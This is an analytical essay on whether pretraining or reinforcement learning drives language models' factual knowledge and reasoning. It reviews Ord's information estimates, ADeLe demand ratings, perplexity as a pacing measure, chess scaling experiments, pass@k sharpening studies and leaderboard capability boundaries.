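In the problem about multiples of 7, a model could mistakenly subtract some numbers twice. If reinforcement learning makes it more likely to check for this mistake, the habit helps with thousands of other counting problems. The habit also takes little information to acquire. Suppose a model has eight equally likely ways of starting such a problem, and only one works. Picking out that one takes three bits, compared with nine bits for the university's founding date, which answers only one question.

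This difference matters because reinforcement learning provides so little information. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how much pretraining provides by comparison. A model's vocabulary has 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so a model that knew nothing would learn about 16 bits from seeing which token comes next. Once it knows how common each token is, that falls to about 11 bits. When it can also use the preceding text to predict the next token, it learns about 3 bits, which Ord takes as typical of most of pretraining.

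For reinforcement learning, Ord starts from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model whose first version wrote about 12,000 tokens per competition mathematics problem. One bit over 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token, or 1/30,000 of what pretraining provides. His estimate of a millionth is for tasks that take a person an hour or more, where he guesses a model writes a million tokens.

Ord checks the 3-bit figure against GPT-4, which he takes to have about 10^12 parameters and to have been trained on about 10^13 tokens. At roughly 30 bits of memory per parameter, that is 3 bits per token. This memory estimate is generous, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only 2 bits of facts per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 would have kept about 0.2 bits per token of pretraining, which is still 200,000 times as much per token as a model can learn from a million-token attempt.

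Reinforcement learning is a particularly poor way to teach facts, because the model must produce the right answer before training can reinforce it. If the model assigns equal probability to 500 possible founding years, it will need about 500 attempts on average to produce the right one. At that success rate, each pass-or-fail result provides about 0.02 bits of information. One sentence of pretraining text that states the year provides all of the roughly nine bits needed to identify it, though the fact may have to appear many times before the model retains it. If the answer is a name the model has never seen, the model may never produce it.

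The argument applies only to post-training that scores a model's attempts. A developer can also teach a model drug interactions by supervised fine-tuning on a pharmacology textbook. This works much as pretraining does, so that text should count as pretraining in this account, even though it comes later.

Ord lists reasons not to rely too heavily on his calculation. Graded rewards may provide more than one bit of information, and bits differ in value. For example, knowing whether a proof worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

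Ord thinks reasoning models succeed because reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills very well. DeepMind's game-playing systems became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. If he is right that language models are similar, *e* will be large for the kinds of problem a developer trained on and small for others, and a single value for reasoning won't show the difference.

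### Rating questions by what they demand

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) sorted benchmark questions by what makes them hard. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates each question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and quantitative reasoning. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life, and on most of these level 3 means high school and level 5 means graduate study. The last two rate how unusual the question is and how long a person would need to answer it.

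GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, giving nearly 290,000 ratings. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people had agreed on.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They calculate the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of the natural sciences, 3,785 questions qualified and the ability was 4.3.

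Adding another model to the study wouldn't change that 4.3, whereas a capability index depends on which models and benchmarks go into it. The ADeLe Team gives another reason to define abilities in advance in its 2026 *Nature* study. Factor analysis finds only abilities on which the sampled models differ, so it misses any that all the models have or all lack. Choosing the scales in advance avoids this problem, but it doesn't prove that the 18 abilities are separate, since a model could improve on all of them together.

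In practice they didn't all improve together. The study covered 15 models:

- six from OpenAI, from the small Babbage-002 to o1
- five Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters
- four Qwen models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, which had learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1

Abilities on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Quantitative and logical reasoning were clearly higher in the six models that reason at length (o1, o1-mini and the four Qwen models), even in the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

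The difference did not show in the models' average scores. The Qwen model with 14 billion parameters answered 69.8% of all questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-405B, with 29 times as many parameters, answered 68.3%. A hospital comparing only these scores would have no reason to prefer either model, but the pattern Zhou and colleagues found suggests that Llama would be the better choice for questions about rare drug interactions.

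The sample is small, and it doesn't isolate reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues didn't test ordinary Qwen models of the same sizes, so some of the Qwen models' advantage in reasoning may come from their pretraining. The four Qwen models also had no reinforcement learning of their own, so their reinforcement-learning compute in the equation for *R* would be zero. They were fine-tuned on text written by a model that did have it, which shows that fine-tuning with little compute can pass on the results of another model's reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1, which answered 71.3% and 84.3% of all questions correctly, are a cleaner comparison, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of either.

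Size also mattered among the models that reason at length. The smallest Qwen model got 35.3% right and the largest 74.8%. Knowledge explains some of that gap, but it is hard to believe that it explains all of it, and the strong version of this view requires it to explain nearly all.

Models that reason at length were also better at picking out relevant information and at working out what people believe. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code doesn't obviously train the second skill, so this is some evidence against Ord's view that the effects of reinforcement learning are narrow. However, the result is based on only about 300 questions.

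The ratings do capture much of what makes a question hard. Zhou and colleagues used them to train a program that predicts which questions a given model will get right. About 84% of the time, the program gave a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one it got wrong. On benchmarks left out of its training, it did so about 75% of the time.

### More parameters or more text

ADeLe relates knowledge to model size, but larger models are usually also trained on more text. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, separated model size from the amount of text by holding pretraining compute fixed. A budget of 6 × 10^18 operations, for example, is enough to train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine budgets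 of up to 3 × 10^21 operations. At each budget, they looked for the model size with the lowest loss on the correct answers.

For a given amount of compute, the models that did best on knowledge questions had more parameters and were trained on less text than the usual optimum, which developers choose by loss on general text, while those that did best on code had fewer parameters and more text. This may have been only because the models needed to see more code, which made up just 20% of the training text, against 58% for text rich in facts. Roberts and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment at the smallest compute budget with different mixtures of text. The best model size rose for both skills as the share of relevant text rose, but at equal shares it was still larger for knowledge. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code.

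Two models can therefore have identical pretraining compute and differ in both knowledge and coding. The equations would need separate terms for parameters and text to reflect that. The study also counts against the strong version of the account, because the models' loss on code fell as the pretraining budget grew, even though none of them had any reinforcement learning. This evidence is indirect, because Roberts and colleagues used code as a stand-in for reasoning and measured loss rather than whether the programs worked. Their largest model was also small by current standards.

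*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) reports results that seem to contradict this view. In two families of open models, OPT and Pythia, accuracy on a test described as knowledge-intensive stayed between 19% and 20% as model size increased, even though loss on the same test fell by 31%. Accuracy in arithmetic rose from 2.4% to 31%. Marín concludes that scaling these families beyond one or two billion parameters improves their performance on knowledge tasks very little.

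The test was poorly suited to this purpose. Its 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, including some on abstract algebra, require working through problems at least as much as recalling facts. Every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. When a test is too hard for all the models, their scores will be flat regardless of differences in their knowledge. The same thing happens on Li's most obscure level, where ten times as many parameters add only about 2 points, compared with 30 on the fourth level. Marín's figures are also hard to reconcile with one another, because in a second experiment in the same paper, two of the OPT models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU before any changes were made to them.

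The models Marín tested in January 2024 were also old. They dated from 2022 and 2023 and had trained on no more than about 300 billion tokens, a small fraction of the data used to train later models. The largest had 30 billion parameters. Li's sample includes models more than fifty times that size. In that sample, accuracy at the third level of obscurity rises from almost zero in models with under a billion parameters to 97% in the largest.

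## The view that pretraining sets the level of every ability

Larger models recall more facts, and Roberts and colleagues found that loss on code falls with more pretraining, even without reinforcement learning. If pretraining improves reasoning as well as knowledge, perhaps it alone determines how capable a model can be, and later training determines only how much of that capability users see. Pachocki argues for a similar view and proposes that developers use log-perplexity as a shared measure of progress.

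### Prediction as compression

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is equivalent to training a predictor. A program that gives the next token a probability *p* can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a one-in-eight chance takes about three bits. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's held-out code and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since got below 0.8. Dividing by ln 2 converts these figures to bits per token, so ten thousand tokens of that code would take about 14,300 bits with GPT-3.5 and about 11,000 with a model at 0.76.

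Compressing text better can require more intelligence, though the connection isn't obvious. Suppose a file contains the line "assert total([2, 5, 8]) ==". To give the next token, 15, a high probability, a model has to recognise that the function adds numbers, and then add them. A model can predict most tokens from grammar or familiar phrases alone. Once it predicts those well, a larger share of its remaining error comes from tokens like the 15.

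Pachocki links particular abilities to particular levels of loss. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. If loss kept falling at the rate it has since February 2026, it would go from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better.

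Taken literally, the view implies that two base models with the same loss are equally capable whatever training follows. OpenAI's figures rule this out. GPT-5.2 is far more capable than GPT-4, yet Mowshowitz sees so little difference between their losses that he credits almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years to post-training and reasoning models. As Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Pachocki himself concedes that loss does not measure advances outside pretraining.

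A more defensible version is that, if two models get the same later training, the one with the lower pretraining loss will do better at everything. This would fit the account in Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, in which pretraining gives a model its knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness, the software around the model, lets it apply the knowledge to a task.

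### The acceleration of 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models to get their two rates of decline, 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about seven times that since. They left out an internal model that OpenAI also plotted. Thirteen points don't determine two slopes very precisely. METR now says the recent rate is four to ten times the earlier one, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

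If loss determined ability, capability indices should have sped up at the same time. Techkoll reports that METR sees no such break in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index. A curved relation between loss and the index wouldn't explain this, because along any smooth curve, a small fall in loss just before February would raise the index by about as much as an equal fall just after. If loss began falling seven times as fast, the index should have begun rising roughly seven times as fast. The ECI includes other developers' models, which would dilute a change at OpenAI but probably not hide it completely.

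In a note of 5 December, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest an explanation, which is that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, and that progress in this can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly moves. The balance between loss and token use has varied over time in OpenAI's models. On their account, better use of long answers kept the indices rising when loss was nearly flat, and contributed less once pretraining improved again. This is a hypothesis, and METR reviews notes of this kind less thoroughly than its research reports. If it is right, loss is one of at least two things that determine the scores, a conclusion Kaplan also reaches from Anthropic's models.

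The break may also reflect OpenAI's past difficulties more than a new pace of progress. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research and spare computing capacity in quick succession. Anthropic's figures fit this fairly well. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and that METR attributes part of the difference to Anthropic's loss having kept falling before then. The shape of OpenAI's curve could also be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but reports that Toby Ord has raised the concern and that OpenAI admits the held-out text is small.

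OpenAI plotted loss against date. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training operations, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from more compute and how much from better data and methods. Without that, OpenAI's plot is evidence about the results of pretraining but not about the effect of pretraining compute.

### What a loss on code can show

The hospital's question about rare drug interactions is a long way from OpenAI's codebase. Code does contain facts, such as the name of a library function or the boiling point of ethanol in a chemistry program, but an average over all tokens hardly registers the rare ones. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on an obscure fact, and a model goes from giving those tokens a probability of 1% to giving them 50%. Its recall has improved enormously, but its loss falls by only

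ln(0.50 / 0.01) / 1,000 ≈ 0.004.

That is less than a fifth of the typical yearly drop in OpenAI's loss before 2026. The difference would be larger on held-out medical text, but even there most tokens are easy to predict.

Loss on code could still be a good indirect guide if models that predict code well also predict everything else well. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov checked this for the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models. He calculated loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, using only text from after the models' training cutoffs. The three losses correlated strongly, and Ivanov concludes that OpenAI's choice of code doesn't matter much.

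That conclusion is reasonable for ranking models of very different sizes, such as Ivanov's, which ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. A trillion-parameter model will usually predict any kind of text better than one with 8 billion, so the losses would correlate even if code and facts had different requirements. The correlation gives the conclusion little support when two models are similar in size and one was trained on more code. Roberts and colleagues found that at a fixed compute budget, the best model for facts has more parameters and less training text than the best model for code. A developer could therefore lower a model's loss on code while improving its factual recall much less.

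Ivanov also used the data to predict each model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date. Together they accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI. Among models with the same loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the strongest open-weight models. Loss therefore matters a great deal to the index, but models can improve substantially without any change in loss.

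Comparing laboratories is harder because their tokenizers differ. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token of Anthropic's models. Two equally good models that split the same page into 1,300 and 1,700 tokens might have losses per token of 0.77 and 0.59. The second model would seem to have passed the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities, while the first would not have reached it.

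Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this, and OpenAI staff responded to such criticism by saying that the adjustment is not hard. But laboratories also have to measure loss on the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic used different datasets, so nobody can compare their published curves directly. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. They also illustrate how poorly loss can reflect ability with the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable.

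### Pretraining and reinforcement learning in chess

Only the leading laboratories can vary pretraining and reinforcement learning independently in a large language model, and even for them it would be very expensive. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the two independently in small models that play chess. A computer can check every chess move, and the researchers knew exactly what data their models were trained on.

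They copied the usual stages of training:

- In pretraining, a model learned to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. Four tokens represented each move, and the full collection came to 54 billion tokens.
- In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to write out several possible continuations of a position before choosing one. It wrote these in chess moves, not in words.
- In reinforcement learning, it practised on puzzles. It received a reward of 1 if every move in its solution was correct and 0 otherwise.

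Shen and colleagues pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. For four of these sizes, they took versions with different amounts of pretraining, gave each the same fine-tuning, and then applied reinforcement learning, for 36 combinations in all. They tested the models on 1,480 separate puzzles in five grades of difficulty.

Within the range they studied, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added a roughly constant amount to a model's score. They summarise the results in one equation:

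score = *f*(pretraining loss) + *g*(parameters, tokens) × log₁₀(*C* / *C*₀).

Here *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and *C*₀ is a fixed reference amount. The first term is the score at *C*₀, and *g* is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in *C*.

Pretraining affected both terms. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and this relationship strengthened with more reinforcement learning. The absolute rank correlation between loss and score was 0.93 at 10^16 operations of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10^20. Loss was a worse predictor of scores measured before reinforcement learning. We would expect this pattern if pretraining determines a model's potential and reinforcement learning helps the model reach it.

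The gain from each tenfold increase also grew with pretraining, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens (a correlation of 0.84). Larger models gained slightly faster too, but the number of tokens mattered more.

Suppose, for example, that after 10^18 operations of reinforcement learning, a briefly pretrained model solves 30% of the puzzles and gains 5 percentage points with each tenfold increase, while a longer-pretrained model solves 40% and gains 8. After 10^20 operations, they solve 40% and 56%, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 16. But the weaker model now matches the stronger model's score at 10^18 operations, so a developer can make up for weak pretraining by using more reinforcement learning, in this case 100 times as much.

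For chess, this rules out the strong version of the two-input account, in which pretraining makes almost no difference to reasoning. It also shows a flaw in the weak version's equation for *R*, which adds the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning. In chess, more pretraining makes reinforcement learning more productive, so *e* is not a constant.

Reinforcement learning also affects the level, since at any given loss, more of it raised the score. With a small total budget, Shen and colleagues got the best results by using nearly all of it for pretraining. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters.

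These results are limited evidence about language models. The equation describes only the stretch before scores level off, and Shen and colleagues fitted it to puzzles of intermediate difficulty. A more basic limit is that the training data, the loss and the scores all covered one subject, chess. A language model learns thousands of subjects at once, and the chess results can't show whether a single loss predicts ability in all of them, as the view requires.

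Shen and colleagues made a partial check with a language model of 1 billion parameters, which they trained on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text. They saved 14 versions during training, starting at 10 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Again, versions with lower loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and those trained on more tokens improved faster.

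But all 14 versions came from one model, so loss fell as the number of tokens rose. Unlike the chess experiment, which used models of several sizes, this one can't separate the effect of loss from the effect of the number of tokens. It also tested only mathematics.

### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen a model?

The view would be much stronger if reinforcement learning could do no more than make a model choose reliably among answers it could already produce. Researchers call this sharpening, and they usually test for it with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

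pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

In 2025 Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the base models matched or beat them. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens reasoning patterns that the base model already tends to produce.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its success rate over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and a harder one 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier problem 90% of the time and never solves the harder one. Its average pass@1 rises from 17.5% to 45%. But with 32 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves the easier one and has an 81% chance of solving the harder one, for an average of about 90%.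 The trained model averages only 50% because it never solves the harder problem.

A high pass@*k* isn't always a sign of ability. A model that guesses the right number one time in a hundred has a 92% chance of getting it right at least once in 256 attempts. The extra attempts help a user only if someone or something can pick out the correct one. For the hospital, which needs one reliable answer, sharpening is a real improvement.

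Shen and colleagues found the same overall pattern in chess. Pass@1 kept rising with reinforcement learning, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in all but the smallest of the four models. For the larger models, additional pretraining often raised pass@16 more than the same compute used for reinforcement learning.

They could also look at the probability of each move. Pure sharpening would raise every probability to the same power and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. With a power of 2, moves at 60%, 30% and 10% would go to about 78%, 20% and 2%. The most likely move gains probability, and the ranking stays the same. Reinforcement learning sharpened the chess models on average, but this formula fitted only moderately well, and the best-fitting power varied widely from one position to the next.

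On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also often strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured while the correct move stayed outside the top three. These two results on hard puzzles have opposite effects on pass@16, which helps to explain why it hardly changed.

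Shen and colleagues describe moves with a probability below 5% as nearly absent before training, which may be too strong. A move with a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so a supporter of the sharpening view could fairly say the model already had it. The result still shows that reinforcement learning can change which moves a model prefers, not just how strongly it prefers them.

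*RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, from a team at Harvard, suggests that the usual order of training causes much of the sharpening. The team pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and saved versions throughout. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning, or fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

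When the model had been pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone did as well as the full sequence. Some runs on versions between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve at all, and the 18% comes only from the runs that worked.

When the team applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When they fine-tuned the model first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, as the sharpening view predicts. The fine-tuning used one worked solution per problem, which may have narrowed the range of methods the model would try. Fine-tuning on all available solutions, about 23 per problem, gave a higher pass@32 than reinforcement learning did. The chess models had also been fine-tuned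 before reinforcement learning, so their flat pass@16 is consistent with this explanation.

These results weaken the claim that reinforcement learning can only sharpen existing abilities, but they don't refute Yue and colleagues' result, which concerns large numbers of attempts. An answer that a base model fails to produce in 32 attempts might appear in a thousand. The results also come from a small model on easy problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model worked less well.

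When the Harvard team quadrupled the model's parameters, its MATH scores rose both before and after reinforcement learning, but the gain from reinforcement learning was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and other reasoning text to pretraining made that gain much larger. In the chess results, the number of pretraining tokens also mattered more than model size for how fast a model improved.

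Factual recall depends mostly on the number of parameters. Pretraining therefore seems to affect knowledge and reasoning differently, with parameters storing facts and relevant text preparing a model to learn from practice. Two developers could reach the same loss with different combinations of parameters and text, which would give their models different strengths.

The Harvard team also tested the models on six benchmarks outside mathematics. Scores stayed almost the same after reinforcement learning and fell by 4 to 8 points on average after fine-tuning. The two-input account predicts the reinforcement learning result. That result fits poorly with the view that one general ability explains the scores, because large gains in mathematics should then have come with gains elsewhere.

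### Reasoning with and without written steps

Both the chess models and the mathematics models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text without doing that. To predict the 15 after "total([2, 5, 8]) ==", a model can't first write that 2 and 5 make 7, so it has to do the addition in a single pass through its layers. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki says that written reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity, so a model may become much better at using written steps without its loss improving.

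Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that the ability to reason without writing it out closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Together with METR's suggestion that models differ in how well they use long outputs, this is a reason to split the reasoning score *R* in two. Let *U* be a model's score when it must give the answer alone, and *W* its score when it may write as much as it likes:

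*U* = *c*₁ + *d*₁ log(pretraining compute)

*W* = *c*₂ + *d*₂ log(pretraining compute) + *e* log(reinforcement-learning compute) + *f* log(inference compute),

where, if the chess result holds for language models, *e* grows with the number of pretraining tokens. Pachocki's view would then be close to right about *U* and incomplete about *W*.

Most published scores can't test this, because they don't fully separate the two. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 36% on competition mathematics without extended reasoning doesn't isolate *U*, because a model in that mode can still write out steps in its answer. A proper test would allow only the final number. If the split is right, a model with a larger pretraining run and little reinforcement learning should beat a smaller, heavily trained reasoning model on that test, but might lose to it on the same problems if both could write out their working.

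## Knowledge and reasoning scores of open-weight models at equal pretraining compute

Some developers let anyone download their base models, so thousands of people have post-trained a large language model, though few can afford to pretrain one. Post-trained models built on the same base have the same pretraining compute, so differences in their scores come from post-training. Comparing the best models built on a small base with the best built on a large one shows what more pretraining adds.

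Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and tested another 2,400 themselves. The leaderboard was a public table of test scores run by Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, and anyone could enter a model. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, was the base of 633 entries.

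### Six tests and a boundary

Every model took the same six tests. The last column of the table gives the score that Zhang and colleagues consider attainable with 10^24 operations of pretraining, about enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Form of answer | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many academic subjects, with some reasoning | One of 10 options | 56.3% |
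| GPQA | Graduate-level science | One of 4 options | 42.4% |
| BBH | 23 varied tasks, from arithmetic and logic to detecting sarcasm | One of 2 to 19 options | 70.0% |
| MuSR | Solutions to murder mysteries and other problems about 1,000 words long | One of 2, 3 or 5 options | 53.5% |
| MATH Level 5 | Solutions to hard high-school competition problems | Written by the model | 53.9% |
| IFEval | Text that obeys instructions such as "include keyword x" | Written by the model | 82.8% |

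"Attainable" has an exact meaning here. For each test, Zhang and colleagues plotted every model's score against the pretraining compute of its base. They then fitted a curve that about 98% of the models at each level of compute should fall on or below, which they call a capability boundary. It is S-shaped:

boundary = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *βz*))),

where *z* is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute. The curve climbs from a floor of *y*₀ towards a ceiling of *y*₀ + *L*, and *β*, which can't be negative, determines how steeply.

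The method uses the pinball loss, which penalises errors unequally, to place the curve near the top of the models' scores instead of through the middle, as ordinary curve fitting would. A model 10 points above the curve adds 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 to the total error, while a model 10 points below adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. Raising the curve by a point therefore subtracts 0.98 from the total error for each model above it and adds 0.02 for each model below it. The two balance when 2 models in every 100 are above the curve.

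The mean score would understate what a base model makes possible, because many entries on a public leaderboard are weak. The maximum would make a popular base look better just because more people had tried it. The best of 50 models typically lands at about the 98th percentile of everything people might build on that base, and the best of 600 at about the 99.8th.

A single suspicious entry can also set the maximum score. A model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next best scores among models built on the same base were 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, but they note that others usually reproduce a real improvement.

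A boundary still reflects only the models people have built. If nobody has applied a good method to a base model, the estimate for that model's level of compute will be too low.

### What post-training added

Base models already scored close to the boundary for their compute on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. This is roughly what the two-input account predicts.

Zhang and colleagues also compared each base model with its own best descendant. The gains were again largest on IFEval and MATH, and much smaller on MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBH and MuSR, across the whole range of pretraining compute. Choosing the best of many descendants exaggerates every gain, because some of those chosen scored well partly by luck. But luck should raise scores on all six tests, so it is unlikely to explain why the gains were small on four of them.

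The BBH and MuSR results are a problem for the two-input account. Both tests consist of multi-step problems that a program can mark, yet post-training improved scores on them about as little as on MMLU-Pro. Of the three tests that are mainly about reasoning, only MATH fits the account. Scores improved as clearly on IFEval as on MATH, but IFEval tests no knowledge and little reasoning.

The comparison offers some support for the view that pretraining sets a model's potential and later training brings it out. Base models with more compute quite often scored below those with less, whereas the upper limit for post-trained models rose with compute much more regularly. On MuSR, larger base models did no better than smaller ones, but they had a clearer lead after post-training. Similarly, pretraining loss predicted the scores of Shen and colleagues' chess models better after reinforcement learning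 than before it. However, some of the regularity in the upper limit may come from the method, because the fitted boundary can't fall as compute rises.

### Which boundaries moved

If the attainable score depended on pretraining compute alone, a boundary fitted to earlier models would still hold for later ones. Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods, one ending in June 2024 and one for each of the next three quarters, to March 2025. They fitted boundaries in each period and counted how many of the next period's models fell on or below them, again with a target of 98%.

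On MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBH and MuSR, the share of new models that exceeded the old boundary was within 2 percentage points of the target. The share was too high on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, IFEval, especially between the first period and the second.

A margin of 2 points is not very demanding, because a boundary drawn at a score of 100% would cover every model and still miss the target by only 2 points. This measure can therefore detect a boundary that is too low but not one that is too high. The pinball loss increases when a boundary is too high, and it was also stable on the four tests, which makes the result more convincing. Using pretraining compute reduced the average miss across all six tests moderately, from 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute to 2.2 points.

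Three months is also a short time, and many models in successive periods had the same base. The 2,400 extra models extend the test to releases up to March 2026 and to newer families such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. The leaderboard's boundaries still held as upper limits on every benchmark except MATH, where several of the newest models scored well above the boundary.

The rise on MATH occurred mainly among models with a lot of pretraining compute, with little sign of one among those with less. The two-input equation for reasoning predicts the same rise in log-odds at every level of pretraining, so the MATH results look more like those from chess, where reinforcement learning achieved more after longer pretraining. Another possible explanation is that people put more effort into post-training the stronger base models.

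Leaked test questions could raise mathematics scores too. To check, Zhang and colleagues used the scores of 90 leading models on another test, MATH-500, to predict their scores on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. Models released after the competition did slightly better than predicted, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.15). This is little evidence that MATH Level 5 scores are free of leakage, because the problems in that test had been public since 2021, before any model in the study was released.

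### Small models that are good at mathematics

Zhang and colleagues fitted a second model to see how much the number of parameters matters and whether that has changed:

log-odds of the boundary = *α* + *βx* + *φ*(*t*) + *δg* + *θxg*.

Here *x* is the logarithm of the number of parameters, *φ*(*t*) is a smooth trend over time, and *g* is 0 for early models and 1 for late ones. The effect of size is *β* for early models and *β* + *θ* for late ones.

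| | MATH Level 5 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary for 13 billion parameters, earliest models | 3% | 15% |
| Boundary for 13 billion parameters, latest models | 94% | 52% |
| Effect of size, early | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Effect of size, late | 0.76 | 0.47 |

The boundary for models with 13 billion parameters is now close to the maximum score on competition mathematics but only just over half the maximum on MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues conclude that model size still limits knowledge and that post-training doesn't remove the advantage of a larger base model.

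But the late size effect in the table is larger on MATH than on MMLU-Pro. If *x* rises by one unit from 13 billion parameters, the MMLU-Pro boundary goes from 52% to 63% and the MATH boundary from 94% to 97%. The gain in knowledge is much bigger in percentage points, but the larger model makes half as many mistakes on MATH and only about a quarter fewer on MMLU-Pro. Near a ceiling, log-odds are the fairer scale, and on that scale size matters more for mathematics. This counts against the strong version of the two-input account. The weak version allows for an effect on mathematics but gives no reason to expect it to be greater than the effect on knowledge.

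These estimates need some caution because log-odds depend on a handful of problems when scores are near 100%, and Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error for the size effects. The early MMLU-Pro figure of 0.00 probably reflects how hard the test was for early models, since guessing among ten options gives 10% and the 13-billion-parameter boundary was only 15%.

Post-training cannot explain all of the rise from 3% to 94%, because this second model holds size constant but not pretraining compute. Training 13 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, and training them on 30 trillion takes fifteen times as many. Developers have greatly increased the number of training tokens for a given model size since 2022, so the later models had more pretraining as well as better post-training.

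Other comparisons in the study fit the two-input account better. On MATH, many models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best smaller model released by then. This was less common on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. On an older version of the leaderboard, which used different tests, only the knowledge test MMLU still showed a clear benefit from compute by the third period. The other tests, including GSM8K's school mathematics problems, showed little or none. Zhang and colleagues suspect that those tests were too old or that their questions had leaked.

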